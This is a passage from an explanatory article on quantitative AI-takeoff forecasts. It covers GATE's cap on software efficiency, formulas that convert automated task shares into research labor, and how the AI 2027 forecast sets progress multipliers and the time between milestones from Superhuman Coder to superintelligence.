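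This makes investment a result of the model, but it requires the strong assumption that a single planner does all the investing. There are no competing companies, no prices and, in the standard version, no doubt about how far automation will go. Real investors can't be sure that AI will ever perform all tasks, and they don't receive all the benefits of their research. *GATE* has optional settings for both problems. One gives the planner several possible automation curves, most of which level off before 100 percent. The other reduces the apparent return on research spending, by a factor of eight by default.

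| Part of the forecast | Full Takeoff Model | *GATE* |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks AI can perform | Assumed curve | Assumed curve |
| Compute for running AI | Modeled, rarely a limit | Modeled, with higher costs for harder tasks |
| Cost and delay of reorganizing work | Left out through the definition of "readily" | Left out |
| Division of compute | Assumed schedules with caps | Planner's choice |
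| Investment | Assumed growth rates, higher after 6% automation | Planner's choice |
| Displaced workers | Move at once to the remaining tasks | Move at once, or never work again, as the user chooses |

Software improves according to the growth equation from the first section, with money in place of research production:

S′/S = θ · S^(−φ) · I^λ

Here I is annual spending on software research, and θ (theta) is a constant set so that the initial growth rate is 70 percent a year. The exponent φ (phi), 0.32 by default, has the same role as β. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much faster software improves when spending rises. Its default in the text of the paper is only 0.14, which is 0.4 for the effect of additional research labor, taken mainly from the history of the chess program Stockfish, multiplied by 0.35 for the extent to which additional money increases research labor.

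With an exponent of 0.14, doubling the budget makes software improve 10 percent faster at a given level of efficiency. Making it improve twice as fast would take about 140 times the money. The equation does not include AI researchers, so automation can speed up software research only by making the economy richer, which gives the planner more to spend. A user can raise λ as high as 1 to represent research that depends less on scarce human experts, but that value applies to the whole run, including the years before AI can do any of the research. The feedback from AI to better AI is therefore much weaker than in the Full Takeoff Model, in which AI takes over research tasks directly.

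### The ceiling on software progress

*GATE* also caps software efficiency. It multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by the fraction of the distance to the cap that remains, measured in factors of ten. The table of default values sets the cap at 10,000 times the efficiency of early 2025, although the accompanying text gives 100,000. With the lower cap, growth falls to half its normal rate once software is 100 times as efficient as in early 2025, and to a quarter at 1,000 times.

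Suppose spending rises just fast enough to offset ideas getting harder to find. Without a ceiling, software efficiency would keep growing at 70 percent a year and reach 1,000 times its starting level after about 10 years. A ceiling of 10^12 would delay this by a year and a half, and a ceiling of 10,000 would delay it by more than eight years.

The ceiling on software gains also determines how much physical compute full automation requires. Under *GATE*'s defaults, the largest training run has to grow by nearly 11 orders of magnitude. Software can contribute at most four and letting AI think for longer another 2.5, so more than four must come from additional hardware. Expanding hardware is slow and expensive in the model. Costs rise steeply with the speed of expansion, in part because chip factories take about two years to build, and about 30 percent of existing hardware wears out each year.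 With a ceiling of 10^12, software could in principle supply the whole increase, and takeoff would not have to wait for new chip factories.

*GATE* describes the ceiling as "highly speculative" and offers three ways to estimate it. The first is to calculate the least compute that could theoretically train an image classifier, which is about 10 orders of magnitude below what a leading classifier used. The second, which the paper attributes to Davidson, compares his 10^36 FLOP for human-level AI with the roughly 10^24 FLOP that a human brain performs in 30 years, which leaves room for about 12 orders of magnitude. The third is based on the decade after 2014, when software improved by about four orders of magnitude, and *GATE* says it is more likely than not that another gain of that size is still possible.

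Only the last of these gives a figure near the default, and it is an estimate of how much further progress is likely, not of where progress must stop. Even the highest ceiling in *GATE*'s recommended range, 10^8, is lower than the other two methods suggest. But those methods also have problems. Image classification is far narrower than general cognitive work, and the brain comparison leaves out whatever evolution contributed before birth and starts from an estimate of 10^36 that nobody can check.

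*GATE* and *AI 2027* differ most on how far software can improve. *GATE* argues for a low ceiling because many standard algorithms already run as fast as mathematics allows, and because software, like hardware, will probably reach limits. In *AI 2027*'s takeoff forecast, AI goes from the Superhuman Coder to superintelligence in about a year at the median with no growth in training compute, so practically all of the improvement has to come from software. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that developers can use a better algorithm almost immediately, whereas a better chip takes a long time to produce in quantity. They see no sign that returns to research skill diminish sharply among the best human researchers, and no reason to think that people are near the limits of intelligence. They estimate that AI could eventually be at least 1,000 times as good as the best people at choosing experiments.

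The two sides are partly addressing different questions. An AI that chose experiments 1,000 times better than any person would find improvements much sooner, but it wouldn't increase the number available to find. A limit on training efficiency is also different from a limit on what AI can do. *GATE* acknowledges that effective compute cannot distinguish an algorithm that reduces the compute needed for existing abilities from one that makes new abilities possible. It also acknowledges that its economic forecasts may be too conservative because they leave out AI's contribution to research in the wider economy.

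*GATE*'s slow takeoff is weak evidence against a software intelligence explosion, because its default settings leave little room for one. To study that possibility with *GATE*, a modeler would need to both raise the ceiling and add AI labor to the equation for software research.

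## Converting a share of tasks into research labor

The growth equation uses research labor, so a modeler who has forecast the task share still has to convert it into an amount of labor. The conversion depends on how much work AI can do on the tasks it has taken over, and on whether extra work on those tasks can make up for a shortage of work on the others. AI that does 90 percent of the tasks multiplies research labor by 10 under one common assumption and by 32 under another.

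### Research labor equivalents

Modelers measure an AI workforce in research labor equivalents, meaning the number of human researchers who would add the same amount of research work. The simplest estimate multiplies the number of copies running at once by their speed and the quality of their work, both relative to a person. Suppose a company runs 2,000 copies, each does five times as much work per week as a human researcher, and half of their output is usable. On the tasks they can do, the copies are equivalent to 5,000 researchers.

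The number of copies a company can run depends on its computing power and how much each copy uses. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that the hardware for one human-equivalent worker costs about $15,000, using a best guess of 10^15 operations per second for the human brain. At that price, $1 billion would buy enough hardware for about 67,000 workers. But this assumes that AI software is as efficient as the brain, so the estimate shows what might become possible and is little guide to today's systems.

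A single total can mislead, because 5,000 equivalents at coding add nothing to the choice of experiments. *GATE* therefore separates the share of tasks that AI can perform from the number of "digital workers" available to perform them. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, makes a similar separation and adds a third quantity, the strength of the bottlenecks between tasks. (He is not the Charles Jones of the growth equation.)

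Here, A is the AI workforce measured in research labor equivalents, so each automated task gets A/f of labor. As in Kwa's model, each remaining task gets L/(1−f) of human labor, up from L before AI.

### When every task is indispensable

Suppose research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, so that extra work on one is useless without more work on all the others. The tasks with the least labor then set the pace. If AI keeps up with the researchers, those are the human tasks, and research labor rises by a factor of

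1/(1−f)

This is Amdahl's law from computer science. Speeding up part of a program cannot make the whole program finish in less time than the remaining part takes.

If f is the share of tasks automated, the AI workforce has to supply the labor of at least f/(1−f) human researchers for each actual human researcher to keep up with them. That ratio is one when f is 50 percent and nine when f is 90 percent. AI labor beyond that amount has no effect.

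Kwa chose this rule as a conservative assumption in his timelines model for METR. He treats the gain as parallel labor, which fits a company where people who used to write code join the colleagues who design experiments. But a researcher who does a whole project alone finishes in half the time if AI instantly does half the work, which is a serial gain. In his note on Anthropic's code output, Kwa (2026) estimates a serial speedup instead. With the exponents from earlier, doubling parallel labor speeds up software progress by a factor of 1.2, and doubling serial labor by nearly 1.5.

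### When tasks can partly replace one another

Fixed proportions are too strict an assumption if a team can do more of one kind of work to make up for doing less of another. For example, when writing code takes almost no effort, researchers can test many ideas quickly and spend less time deciding which ones to test.

Economists represent this with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. Applied to research tasks, it gives

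research labor = [f · (A/f)^ρ + (1−f) · (L/(1−f))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) describes how easily one task substitutes for another. When ρ is 1, tasks are perfect substitutes, and as ρ falls toward minus infinity, the function approaches fixed proportions. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−ρ). The AI Futures Model uses a ρ of about −2 for coding tasks, or an elasticity of about one third.

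When ρ is negative and AI labor is abundant, the first term in the brackets shrinks toward zero, because raising a very large number to a negative power gives a very small one. What remains is (1−f)^(1/ρ) times L/(1−f), so research labor rises by a factor of

(1−f)^(1/ρ − 1)

When ρ is −2, the exponent is −1.5. As ρ falls toward minus infinity, the exponent approaches −1, which gives Amdahl's law again. Jones starts from a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between staff and machines, and his growth formula reduces to the same expression when AI becomes extremely cheap for the work it does.

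The next table gives the increase in research labor under both assumptions and the AI workforce each requires. For ρ = −2, that workforce is the number of equivalents per human researcher needed to reach 90 percent of the full increase.

| Task share f | Labor multiplier, no substitution | AI equivalents needed per human | Labor multiplier, ρ = −2 | AI equivalents needed per human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
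| 20% | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.4 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 5 | 4 | 11 | 17 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 32 | 56 |
| 99% | 100 | 99 | 1,000 | about 2,000 |

At 99 percent, the full CES function therefore gives a company with 100 AI equivalents for each researcher about a 101-fold increase, far below the thousandfold increase from the short formula. The short formula fails at 100 percent, where it gives infinity and the full function gives A. This matters for the AI Futures Model because its curve for the share of coding tasks levels off above 100 percent. The AI Futures Project chose such a curve because it considers it unrealistic that people would always remain better at some important coding tasks.

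A labor multiplier m converts back to a task share of f = 1 − 1/m with no substitution, and f = 1 − m^(−2/3) when ρ = −2.

| Labor multiplier | Task share, no substitution | Task share, ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 37% |
| 5 | 80% | 66% |
| 10 | 90% | 78% |
| 100 | 99% | 95% |

Kwa guessed that AI did between 25 and 50 percent of AI research tasks in January 2026, which under Amdahl's law means 1.33 to 2 times as much labor. With ρ at −2, automating only 17 to 37 percent of the tasks would give the same labor gain. Anyone moving an estimate from one model to another should therefore carry over the labor multiplier and recalculate f.

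The disagreement shrinks when the labor multipliers are converted into progress multipliers. For a 90 percent share, the labor multipliers are 10 and 32, and raising them to the power of 0.275 gives progress multipliers of 1.9 and 2.6.

### When AI labor can make up for almost anything

If tasks substitute for one another easily, f alone no longer determines the labor multiplier. At ρ = 0 the CES function becomes Cobb-Douglas, and research labor is (A/f)^f · (L/(1−f))^(1−f), which grows without limit as A does. The table shows the labor multiplier when AI does half the tasks.

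| AI equivalents per human | No substitution | ρ = −2 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 11 |
| 100 | 2 | 2.8 | 15 | 20 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 2.8 | 72 | 200 | 10,001 |

With ρ at −2, ten AI equivalents per researcher provide about as much research labor as ten thousand. With ρ at 0, going from ten to ten thousand makes research labor more than 30 times as large. At ρ = 1, the task share has no effect, and research labor is the sum of human and AI labor. The short formula is also unreliable when ρ is slightly below zero. At −0.1, it gives a multiplier of 2,048 for a 50 percent share, but even 10,000 AI equivalents per researcher provide only 72. A modeler who expects AI labor to substitute easily for human labor therefore has to forecast the size of the AI workforce as carefully as the task share.

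There is little evidence on ρ in AI research. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa tries to infer from this how well coding substitutes for other research work. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and the two kinds of work were strict complements, code output could at most double. With an elasticity of 0.3, an eightfold rise would require an hour of coding to produce about 114 times as much code, while coding fell to 3.5 percent of researchers' time. Kwa finds this implausible and concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5, so ρ is at least −1. With ρ at −1, the short formula converts a 90 percent share of tasks automated into 100 times as much labor.

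That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because it concerns substitution between coding and everything else, whereas the AI Futures Model's ρ of −2 describes substitution between coding tasks. It also treats a line of AI-written code as equal to a line written by a person. Kwa's rough correction for more verbose AI code reduces the rise from eightfold to about 4.4-fold. With that figure and ρ at −2, his equations imply a sixteenfold speedup in coding and 13 percent of time spent on it, and neither is easy to rule out.

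*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason to expect little substitution between tasks inside one company. In its model, every firm combines its tasks in fixed proportions, and a CES function with a negative ρ describes only the economy as a whole. If AI companies resemble those firms, economy-wide estimates of ρ would overstate how easily they can substitute one task for another.

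### How to weight the tasks

So far f has been a share of tasks, but not everyone agrees on how to count tasks. Suppose a team of ten researchers works 400 hours a week. AI now does the small code fixes and builds the experiments, but people still check the results.

| Work | Tasks per week before AI | Hours before AI | Pay per hour | Human hours now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small code fixes (AI) | 70 | 60 | $100 | 10 |
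| Building experiments (AI) | 20 | 140 | $100 | 30 |
| Choosing experiments and interpreting results | 10 | 200 | $150 | 360 |

The same team has four different values of f.

| Weighting | f | Labor multiplier, no substitution | Labor multiplier, ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 90% | 10 | 32 |
| Hours before AI | 50% | 2 | 2.8 |
| Value, measured by pay before AI | 40% | 1.7 | 2.2 |
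| Current hours | 10% | 1.1 | 1.2 |

If the researchers are interchangeable, the formulas should weight each task by the hours spent on it before AI, because the derivation starts with the same amount of human labor on every task. This team used to spend 200 hours a week choosing and interpreting experiments and now spends 360, or 1.8 times as many. The formula gives 2 because it leaves out the 40 hours they spend checking.

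Weighting by value is better if some people's time is worth more. Coders who earn two thirds as much as their senior colleagues may be only two thirds as productive when they move to senior work. Their 200 hours then count as 133, and total labor on that work rises 1.7-fold, as the table shows. But pay is a poor guide to productivity in many companies, and some coders may have no talent for choosing experiments.

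Counting tasks gives the worst answer here because most tasks are small. Anthropic gives the example of a developer who uses its Claude models for ten code submissions in a day, nine of them minor documentation updates and one a critical infrastructure change. Broad task categories cause a related problem. METR's (2026) note on task substitution points out that, within a category such as writing memos, AI may speed up the particular requests people bring to a chatbot fivefold without doing so for the rest. Counting the whole category as automated would then overstate f.

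Current hours understate f when tasks are complements, a problem Davidson avoids by using fixed 2020 weights. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, corrects for this by multiplying the ratio of hours on AI-assisted work to hours on other work by the speedup raised to the power of one minus the elasticity of substitution. The invented team now spends 360 hours on other work and 40 hours on work that would take 360 without AI, a ninefold speedup. If the elasticity is zero, multiplying the current ratio of 40 to 360 by nine gives 360 to 360, which is the original 50 percent share.

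Confusing the share of time a task took before AI with the share it takes now can lead to large errors. According to Cunningham's tables, if tasks cannot substitute for one another, a fivefold speedup on 10 percent of someone's time raises output by 9 percent when the 10 percent is the share before AI, but by 40 percent when it is the share now. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, the increases are 40 percent and 9 percent, respectively.

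Spending is also a poor direct measure of the share of tasks AI performs. In Jones's model, AI's share of a research budget never exceeds its share of tasks. If ρ is −2 and AI is ten times as cost-effective as people, a laboratory where AI does half the tasks would spend only 18 percent of its budget on AI.

### Partial automation, checking and new tasks

The formulas treat each task as either human or automated. In practice, AI often does part of a task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) models how much of a task's labor AI replaces as a function of the task's complexity, the accuracy required and the accuracy the AI achieves. In its example of a classification task with 500 classes, making a small model 1 percent larger increases the labor it replaces by 0.28 percent, compared with only 0.05 percent for a medium-sized model. The last share of a task's labor can therefore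 be much harder to automate than the first.

Partial automation of tasks also removes some of the benefit of substitution. With ρ at −2, research labor rises 2.8-fold if AI does half the tasks entirely. If AI instead does half of every task and people have to do the other half, each task takes half as much human time and research labor only doubles. The average share automated is 50 percent in both cases.

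Checking AI output takes human time as well. If people need to spend a fraction c of the original time on each automated task, Amdahl's law becomes

1/(1 − f + c·f)

The invented team spends one hour checking work that would have taken nine hours to do, so c is one ninth. At a 90 percent share, the labor multiplier is 5 instead of 10, and at 99 percent it is 8.3 instead of 100. Even complete automation could not raise it above 9 unless checking became faster. The economist Anders Humlum found that roughly half the time people spend using language models goes to managing them, according to MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy. This suggests that c is well above zero in ordinary office use, but it doesn't give a value for c, which also depends on how long the work took before AI.

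New tasks can instead lead a modeler to count too much. In an example from METR, an engineer spends four hours of an eight-hour day on documents, which take one hour each, and four on code submissions, which take five hours each. AI then cuts the time for a code submission to one hour, so the engineer writes four of each per day. Code took up half the hours of the old workday, but it would take up 20 of the 24 hours, or 83 percent, needed to do the new day's work without AI.

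If the value of the work is the square root of documents times code submissions, as METR supposes, the engineer produces 2.24 times as much value with AI, whereas putting 83 percent into Amdahl's law would give a labor multiplier of 6. The engineer can do the old day's work 1.67 times as fast with AI, and would take three times as long to do the new day's work without it, so the right answer lies between these two measures.

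METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people take on only because AI has made it quick. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove in *Formal Uplift* that such tasks can make the time saved on new work exceed the gain in value by an arbitrarily large factor. One of the two researchers began building personal apps when AI could produce a working one in a single attempt. An app that would have taken months now takes minutes, but he hadn't built any before, which suggests that they weren't worth much to him. This is another reason to keep the list of tasks fixed, as Davidson does, and to estimate separately how much any new work adds to research.

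### AI takes the easiest work first

Both conversion formulas treat AI labor as a continuing addition to research. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) argue that AI agents searching for improvements instead soon run out of ones they can find. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches, while people can reach all the apples.

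If λ (lambda) is the fraction of apples within the robot's reach, then

apples remaining = λ · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1−λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are spending on human and AI effort, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. Suppose AI agents can reach half the apples, one unit of spending pays for one agent, and r_A is 1. One agent working alone then removes 32 percent of the apples. If one researcher working alone would also remove 32 percent, two agents are worth 1.5 researchers, and no number of agents is worth more than 1.8 researchers. Multiplying copies by speed and quality would instead count each agent as one researcher, however many agents there were.

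The best strategy in this model is to spend on agents until their returns fall to the human level, then on people. The agents' work puts the company permanently ahead, but human effort afterwards removes the same percentage of the remaining apples as before. Each new generation of AI therefore produces a jump in software efficiency, whereas the task-share formulas produce a lasting increase in that efficiency's growth rate. Progress may still look smooth if companies release models often or if human discoveries keep creating new easy improvements.

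Some of the evidence fits. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 worked, and together they cut training time by about 11 percent. Karpathy described them as real but not groundbreaking. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, two AI contributions saved about 1 percent each, while a new optimization method devised by people saved 21 percent. Cunningham and Shetty are unsure how much agents can contribute. In one passage they estimate that agents in March 2026 could add the equivalent of about a week of professional work to well-studied algorithms, and in another they estimate about a month.

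The argument applies best to searches that use up a limited stock of improvements. Much AI research work, such as writing code for the next experiment, recurs every week, and AI that does this work keeps saving researchers time. The task-share formulas remain the better choice for this kind of work. A modeler could represent the two effects separately, with recurring tasks in f and agents' discoveries as one-time increases in S.

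One-time increases can still lead to an explosion if each enables the next generation of AI to find sufficiently harder improvements. Cunningham and Shetty measure this ability by the length of task that AI can complete. In their model, progress sustains itself if each doubling of that length leads to more than one doubling in the next generation. Whether it does depends on how many fairly easy improvements remain undiscovered, which f does not measure.

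## Setting multipliers milestone by milestone

A modeler can estimate the progress multiplier directly at several AI capability milestones instead of deriving it from the task share, as Kokotajlo and Lifland do in the takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027*. They use two inputs, the multiplier at each milestone and the human-only time, which is how long people would need to reach the next milestone without AI help.

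They replaced this forecast in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The older forecast is still the simplest example of the method, and a reader can reproduce most of its results with a calculator.

### Four milestones

The first two milestones are the 2025 versions of the SC and the SAR, which work at 30 times human speed and in 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers. The third, the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), has the same speed and numbers but does much better work. It is twice as far above the SAR in ability as the SAR is above an AI as good as the company's median researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure these gaps on a logarithmic scale, so if the best researcher's work were worth 4 times the median researcher's, the SIAR's would be worth 16 times the best researcher's. For the last milestone,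 artificial superintelligence (ASI), the same rule applies to every cognitive task.

The forecast assumes that the SC arrives in March 2027, as it does in the scenario.

### Years of human work between milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the human-only time by imagining a company that has just built the SC but is not allowed to use it for research or to train anything with more compute. The time its staff would need to build the SAR depends on what the SC lacks.

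| What stands between SC and SAR | Probability | Human-only time (80% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the SC can already do the rest of the research | 15% | None |
| New training environments that need no more compute than the SC's | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) |
| New training environments that need more compute, unless algorithms improve | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |
| A scientific problem, such as learning from little data | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |

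They summarize this as a 15 percent chance of no gap and otherwise a median gap of 4 years, with an 80 percent range of 1.5 to 10 years. The times are guesses, and the one for a scientific problem is based on game-playing AI, where researchers overcame several similar obstacles in about a decade. They also argue that most obstacles that could delay the SAR in 2027 would have delayed the SC too.

For the gap from SAR to SIAR, they assume that every doubling of all the research done so far improves the quality of AI research labor by a constant factor. They estimate that AI matches the company's median researcher after a total of 10 years of research at the 2025 pace, and that people would need another 5 years to get from there to the SAR. Total research therefore grows 1.5-fold, from 10 years to 15. The step from SAR to SIAR is twice as large as the step from median researcher to SAR, so the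 total has to grow 1.5-fold twice more, from 15 years to nearly 34, which takes about 19 more years of research at the 2025 pace.

This figure is very sensitive to the 5-year input. If people needed 10 years to get from the median researcher to the SAR, total research would double from 10 to 20 years, and reaching the SIAR would take two more doublings, to 80, making the gap 60 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that the longer figure is closer to Davidson's 2022 estimate of the returns to research. They prefer the shorter one because they give more weight to qualitative jumps in what AI can do. Their 80 percent range is 2.3 to 380 years.

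They estimate the last gap, from SIAR to ASI, as a multiple of the previous one. Surpassing the best people in the whole field of AI research, rather than in one company, takes a little less than one more step of that size. Extending that ability to every other cognitive task takes about half a step. They raise the total from 1.25 steps to 1.5. Applying the rule by hand then gives about 80 years. Their simulation, which draws the uncertain inputs at random, gives a median of 95 years and an 80 percent range from 2.4 years to a million. They think the top of that range is probably too high.

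A critic of the forecast singled out this last estimate in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. Each guess builds on the one before, so confidence in the final figure should be much lower than in any single step. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the critic quotes Lifland's two reasons why skill at AI research should carry over to everything else. Managing long projects in varied situations requires skills that are useful almost anywhere, and an AI that learns from very little data could pick up a new field quickly. Lifland agreed that the forecast had not justified the step thoroughly.

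### The Superhuman Coder's multiplier of 5

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into implementing experiments and selecting them, and they count interpreting results as part of selection. The eight researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* described their work similarly, as a loop of hypotheses, experiments and results. They came up with hypotheses quickly but spent a lot of time on implementation.

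The SC speeds up coding perhaps 100-fold. But people still select the experiments, which still take time to run. The multiplier therefore depends on how much more a company could learn from the same computing power if coding took almost no time. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess at five effects.

| Effect of very fast, cheap coding | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Concentrating compute on the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 |
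| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 |
| Wasting less compute | 1.2 to 2 |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots that all copies of the AI share | 0.8 to 1 |
| Combined | 5.8 (3.4 to 10) |

The largest gain comes from concentrating compute. Suppose a company's best team gets 20 percent of the company's compute. Today, giving that team all of it would make its project only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote the next experiment. If the code were ready almost at once, the project could go nearly five times as fast. The company would also waste less compute, because AI could check every experiment for bugs beforehand and stop it as soon as the result was clear. At present, even medium-sized experiments often run overnight with nobody watching.

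Treating the errors in the five guesses as independent gives a combined range of 3.4 to 10. If all five guesses erred in the same direction, their product could be as low as 1.9 or as high as 18. Kokotajlo and Lifland say their actual uncertainty is wider than the calculated range.

They settle on 5 after considering what the list leaves out. The SC would help somewhat with selecting experiments and could build better training environments, which would raise the figure, but the time people spend thinking and planning might hold research back sooner than expected. They are also wary because the same method gives an implausibly high multiplier for the SAR.

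### Three estimates for the Superhuman AI Researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland get that implausible figure, 417, by starting with the SC's multiplier of 5 and multiplying it by further gains from prioritizing compute, debugging experiments and running smaller ones, each a factor of 1.5 to 3. They add smaller gains from more elaborate experiments and larger ones from better research taste, which they attribute to both the number of AI researchers (2 to 8) and their quality (1.5 to 5). They then reduce the product by up to 70 percent to account for shared blind spots. They set the result aside because it "feels too high" and they trust their other two estimates more.

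One of those starts from an ordinary company and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast, with the same compute | 7 | Informal polls about compute |
| The company has 30 times as many researchers | 3 | Judgment |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 | Survey of eight people |
| The researchers are less diverse | 0.25 to 0.95 | A "wild" guess |
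| Combined | 26 (8 to 139) | |

The factor of 7 starts from the earlier guess that researchers with a tenth of their compute would progress 40 percent as fast, which was based on a Slack poll that only six people answered. (In a Twitter poll about having ten times more compute, the median of 185 responses was a speedup of 1.2 to 2.) People who work 30 times as fast have only a thirtieth as much compute per hour of their own work. Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolate that this would reduce the speedup to 22 percent of 30, or about 7, but their formula gives 26 percent, or nearly 8. Lifland would have used 10, because AI doesn't need to sleep, but Kokotajlo preferred 7.

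The factors for speed and numbers are fairly close to the 6.5 and 2.5 given by the exponents used earlier to convert labor into software progress. Those exponents are also largely judgments, so the agreement shows only that the guesses are consistent.

To estimate the factor of 2.5, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go in a company staffed entirely by people as good as its best researcher than in one staffed by people as good as its median. They had guessed 4 before seeing the answers, but the median answer was 6.25. Since a real company already has some of its best people, they credit the SAR with only the square root of this gain, 2.5, which is half of it on a logarithmic scale.

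Their remaining estimate uses interviews from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that every employee had 30 AI copies, each working 30 times as fast, while compute for experiments and training kept growing as usual. The researchers then estimated "the overall pace of frontier lab AI capabilities progress, compared to the current pace".

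| Researcher | Time to make the same progress with the AI copies | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years' progress in 2; 10 years' in 4 or 5; 30 years' in 10 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 2 | 5 years' progress in 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years' progress in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years' progress in 0.3; 10 years' in 3 or 4 | 10, falling to about 3 |
| 5 | 3 years' progress in 1; 10 years' in 1 or 2 | 3, rising to 5 or more |

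The geometric mean is about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this to convert overall progress into software progress, then multiply the result by the same 2.5 to account for better researchers. The simulated result is 24, with a 90 percent range of 5 to 112.

Without the third researcher, the mean would fall from 5 to about 3.6, and the multiplier would be about 18. Forethought found the interviewees through its own professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. Most interviewees saw the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, but they disagreed about how much improving the experiments could compensate. One thought that choosing experiments almost perfectly would be barely better than what competent researchers already do. Another suspected that a few experiments account for most of the value, so better selection could help a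 lot.

Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two estimates were so close (26 and 24), and chose 25. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates include the 2.5 from the same eight people. Only the estimate built by changing a company step by step accounts for the loss of diversity, which roughly halves that estimate. The same reduction would lower the interview estimate to about 12.

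The interviews also cast doubt on the SC's multiplier. When the five researchers separately estimated the benefits of fewer bugs, better experiments and other improvements, their answers multiplied to about 14 on average, nearly three times what they said when asked about the total. Kokotajlo and Lifland got their SC multiplier of 5.8 entirely by multiplying separate guesses. Reducing it in the same proportion would leave about 2. That correction is probably too large, since their list has only five effects and most are small, but a multiplier of 2.5 would be easy to defend.

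The last two multipliers are calculated from the SAR's. In the survey of eight, the median gain from replacing median researchers with the best ones was a factor of 3.25 when respondents considered only research taste. The SIAR is two such jumps above the SAR, and 3.25 squared is about 10, which gives a multiplier of 250. This assumes that better taste helps as much above the human range as within it. For the ASI, another 1.25 tenfold steps would multiply 250 by about 18. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect diminishing returns, so they multiply by only 8 and get 2,000.

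### From multipliers to months

Between milestones, the multiplier rises exponentially with the amount of progress made. Halfway from SC to SAR, measured in years of human work, it is the square root of 5 × 25, or about 11. Adding up the time spent at each value gives the length of the whole gap:

t = (T/a) · (1 − a/b) / ln(b/a)

Here T is the human-only time, a and b are the multipliers at the start and end of the gap, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the multiplier stayed at 5, the gap from SC to SAR would take T/a = 4/5, or 0.8 years. Because the multiplier rises to 25, the rest of the formula reduces the time to 0.40 years.

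| Gap | Human-only time | Multipliers | Time by hand | Simulated median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

The first row differs because the simulation includes the 15 percent chance that the SC is already a SAR. That lowers the median human-only time from 4 years to about 3.4, and the formula then gives 0.34 years.

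The three gaps calculated by hand add up to a little over ten months, but the simulated median for ASI is April 2028, 13 months after the SC. Medians don't simply add up when a gap can be far longer than expected but only slightly shorter.

The next table shows what happens to the first gap if the multipliers for the SC and the SAR are half as large.

| SC multiplier | SAR multiplier | SC to SAR |
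|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 4.8 months |
| 5 | 12.5 | 6.3 months |
| 2.5 | 25 | 7.5 months |
| 2.5 | 12.5 | 9.5 months |

Halving both multipliers doubles the time. The SC's multiplier matters more because progress is slowest at the beginning. With the original values, the first half of the work takes 3.3 months and the second half takes 1.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland derive the multipliers for the SIAR and ASI from the SAR's, so halving the SAR's consistently would halve those as well. If the SC's multiplier were also halved, all three gaps would double, and a hand calculation gives a takeoff of about 1.7 years instead of 0.85.

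The simulation draws the human-only times at random but keeps the multipliers fixed, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list as a limitation. Their 80 percent range for the arrival of ASI, from June 2027 to after 2100, therefore leaves out uncertainty about the multipliers.

Fixing the multipliers probably also exaggerates the slowest outcomes. In a simulation where people would need a million years to get from SIAR to ASI, a multiplier of 2,000 still leaves 500 years of work. But AI might have an unusually large advantage on a problem that hard for people. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that the multiplier would be infinite for a discovery people could never make, and they are unsure how to handle this. The human-only time would also be infinite, so dividing it by the multiplier wouldn't show how long AI would take.

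Professional forecasters from FutureSearch expected a slower takeoff. The median estimate from four of them was 0.55 years from SC to SAR. Three estimated that people would need 11.5 years to get from SAR to SIAR, well below Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19, but that it would still take a year with AI help. Their medians imply an average multiplier of about 12 over that gap, compared with 64 in the table above.

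### Does the slowest activity cap the multiplier?

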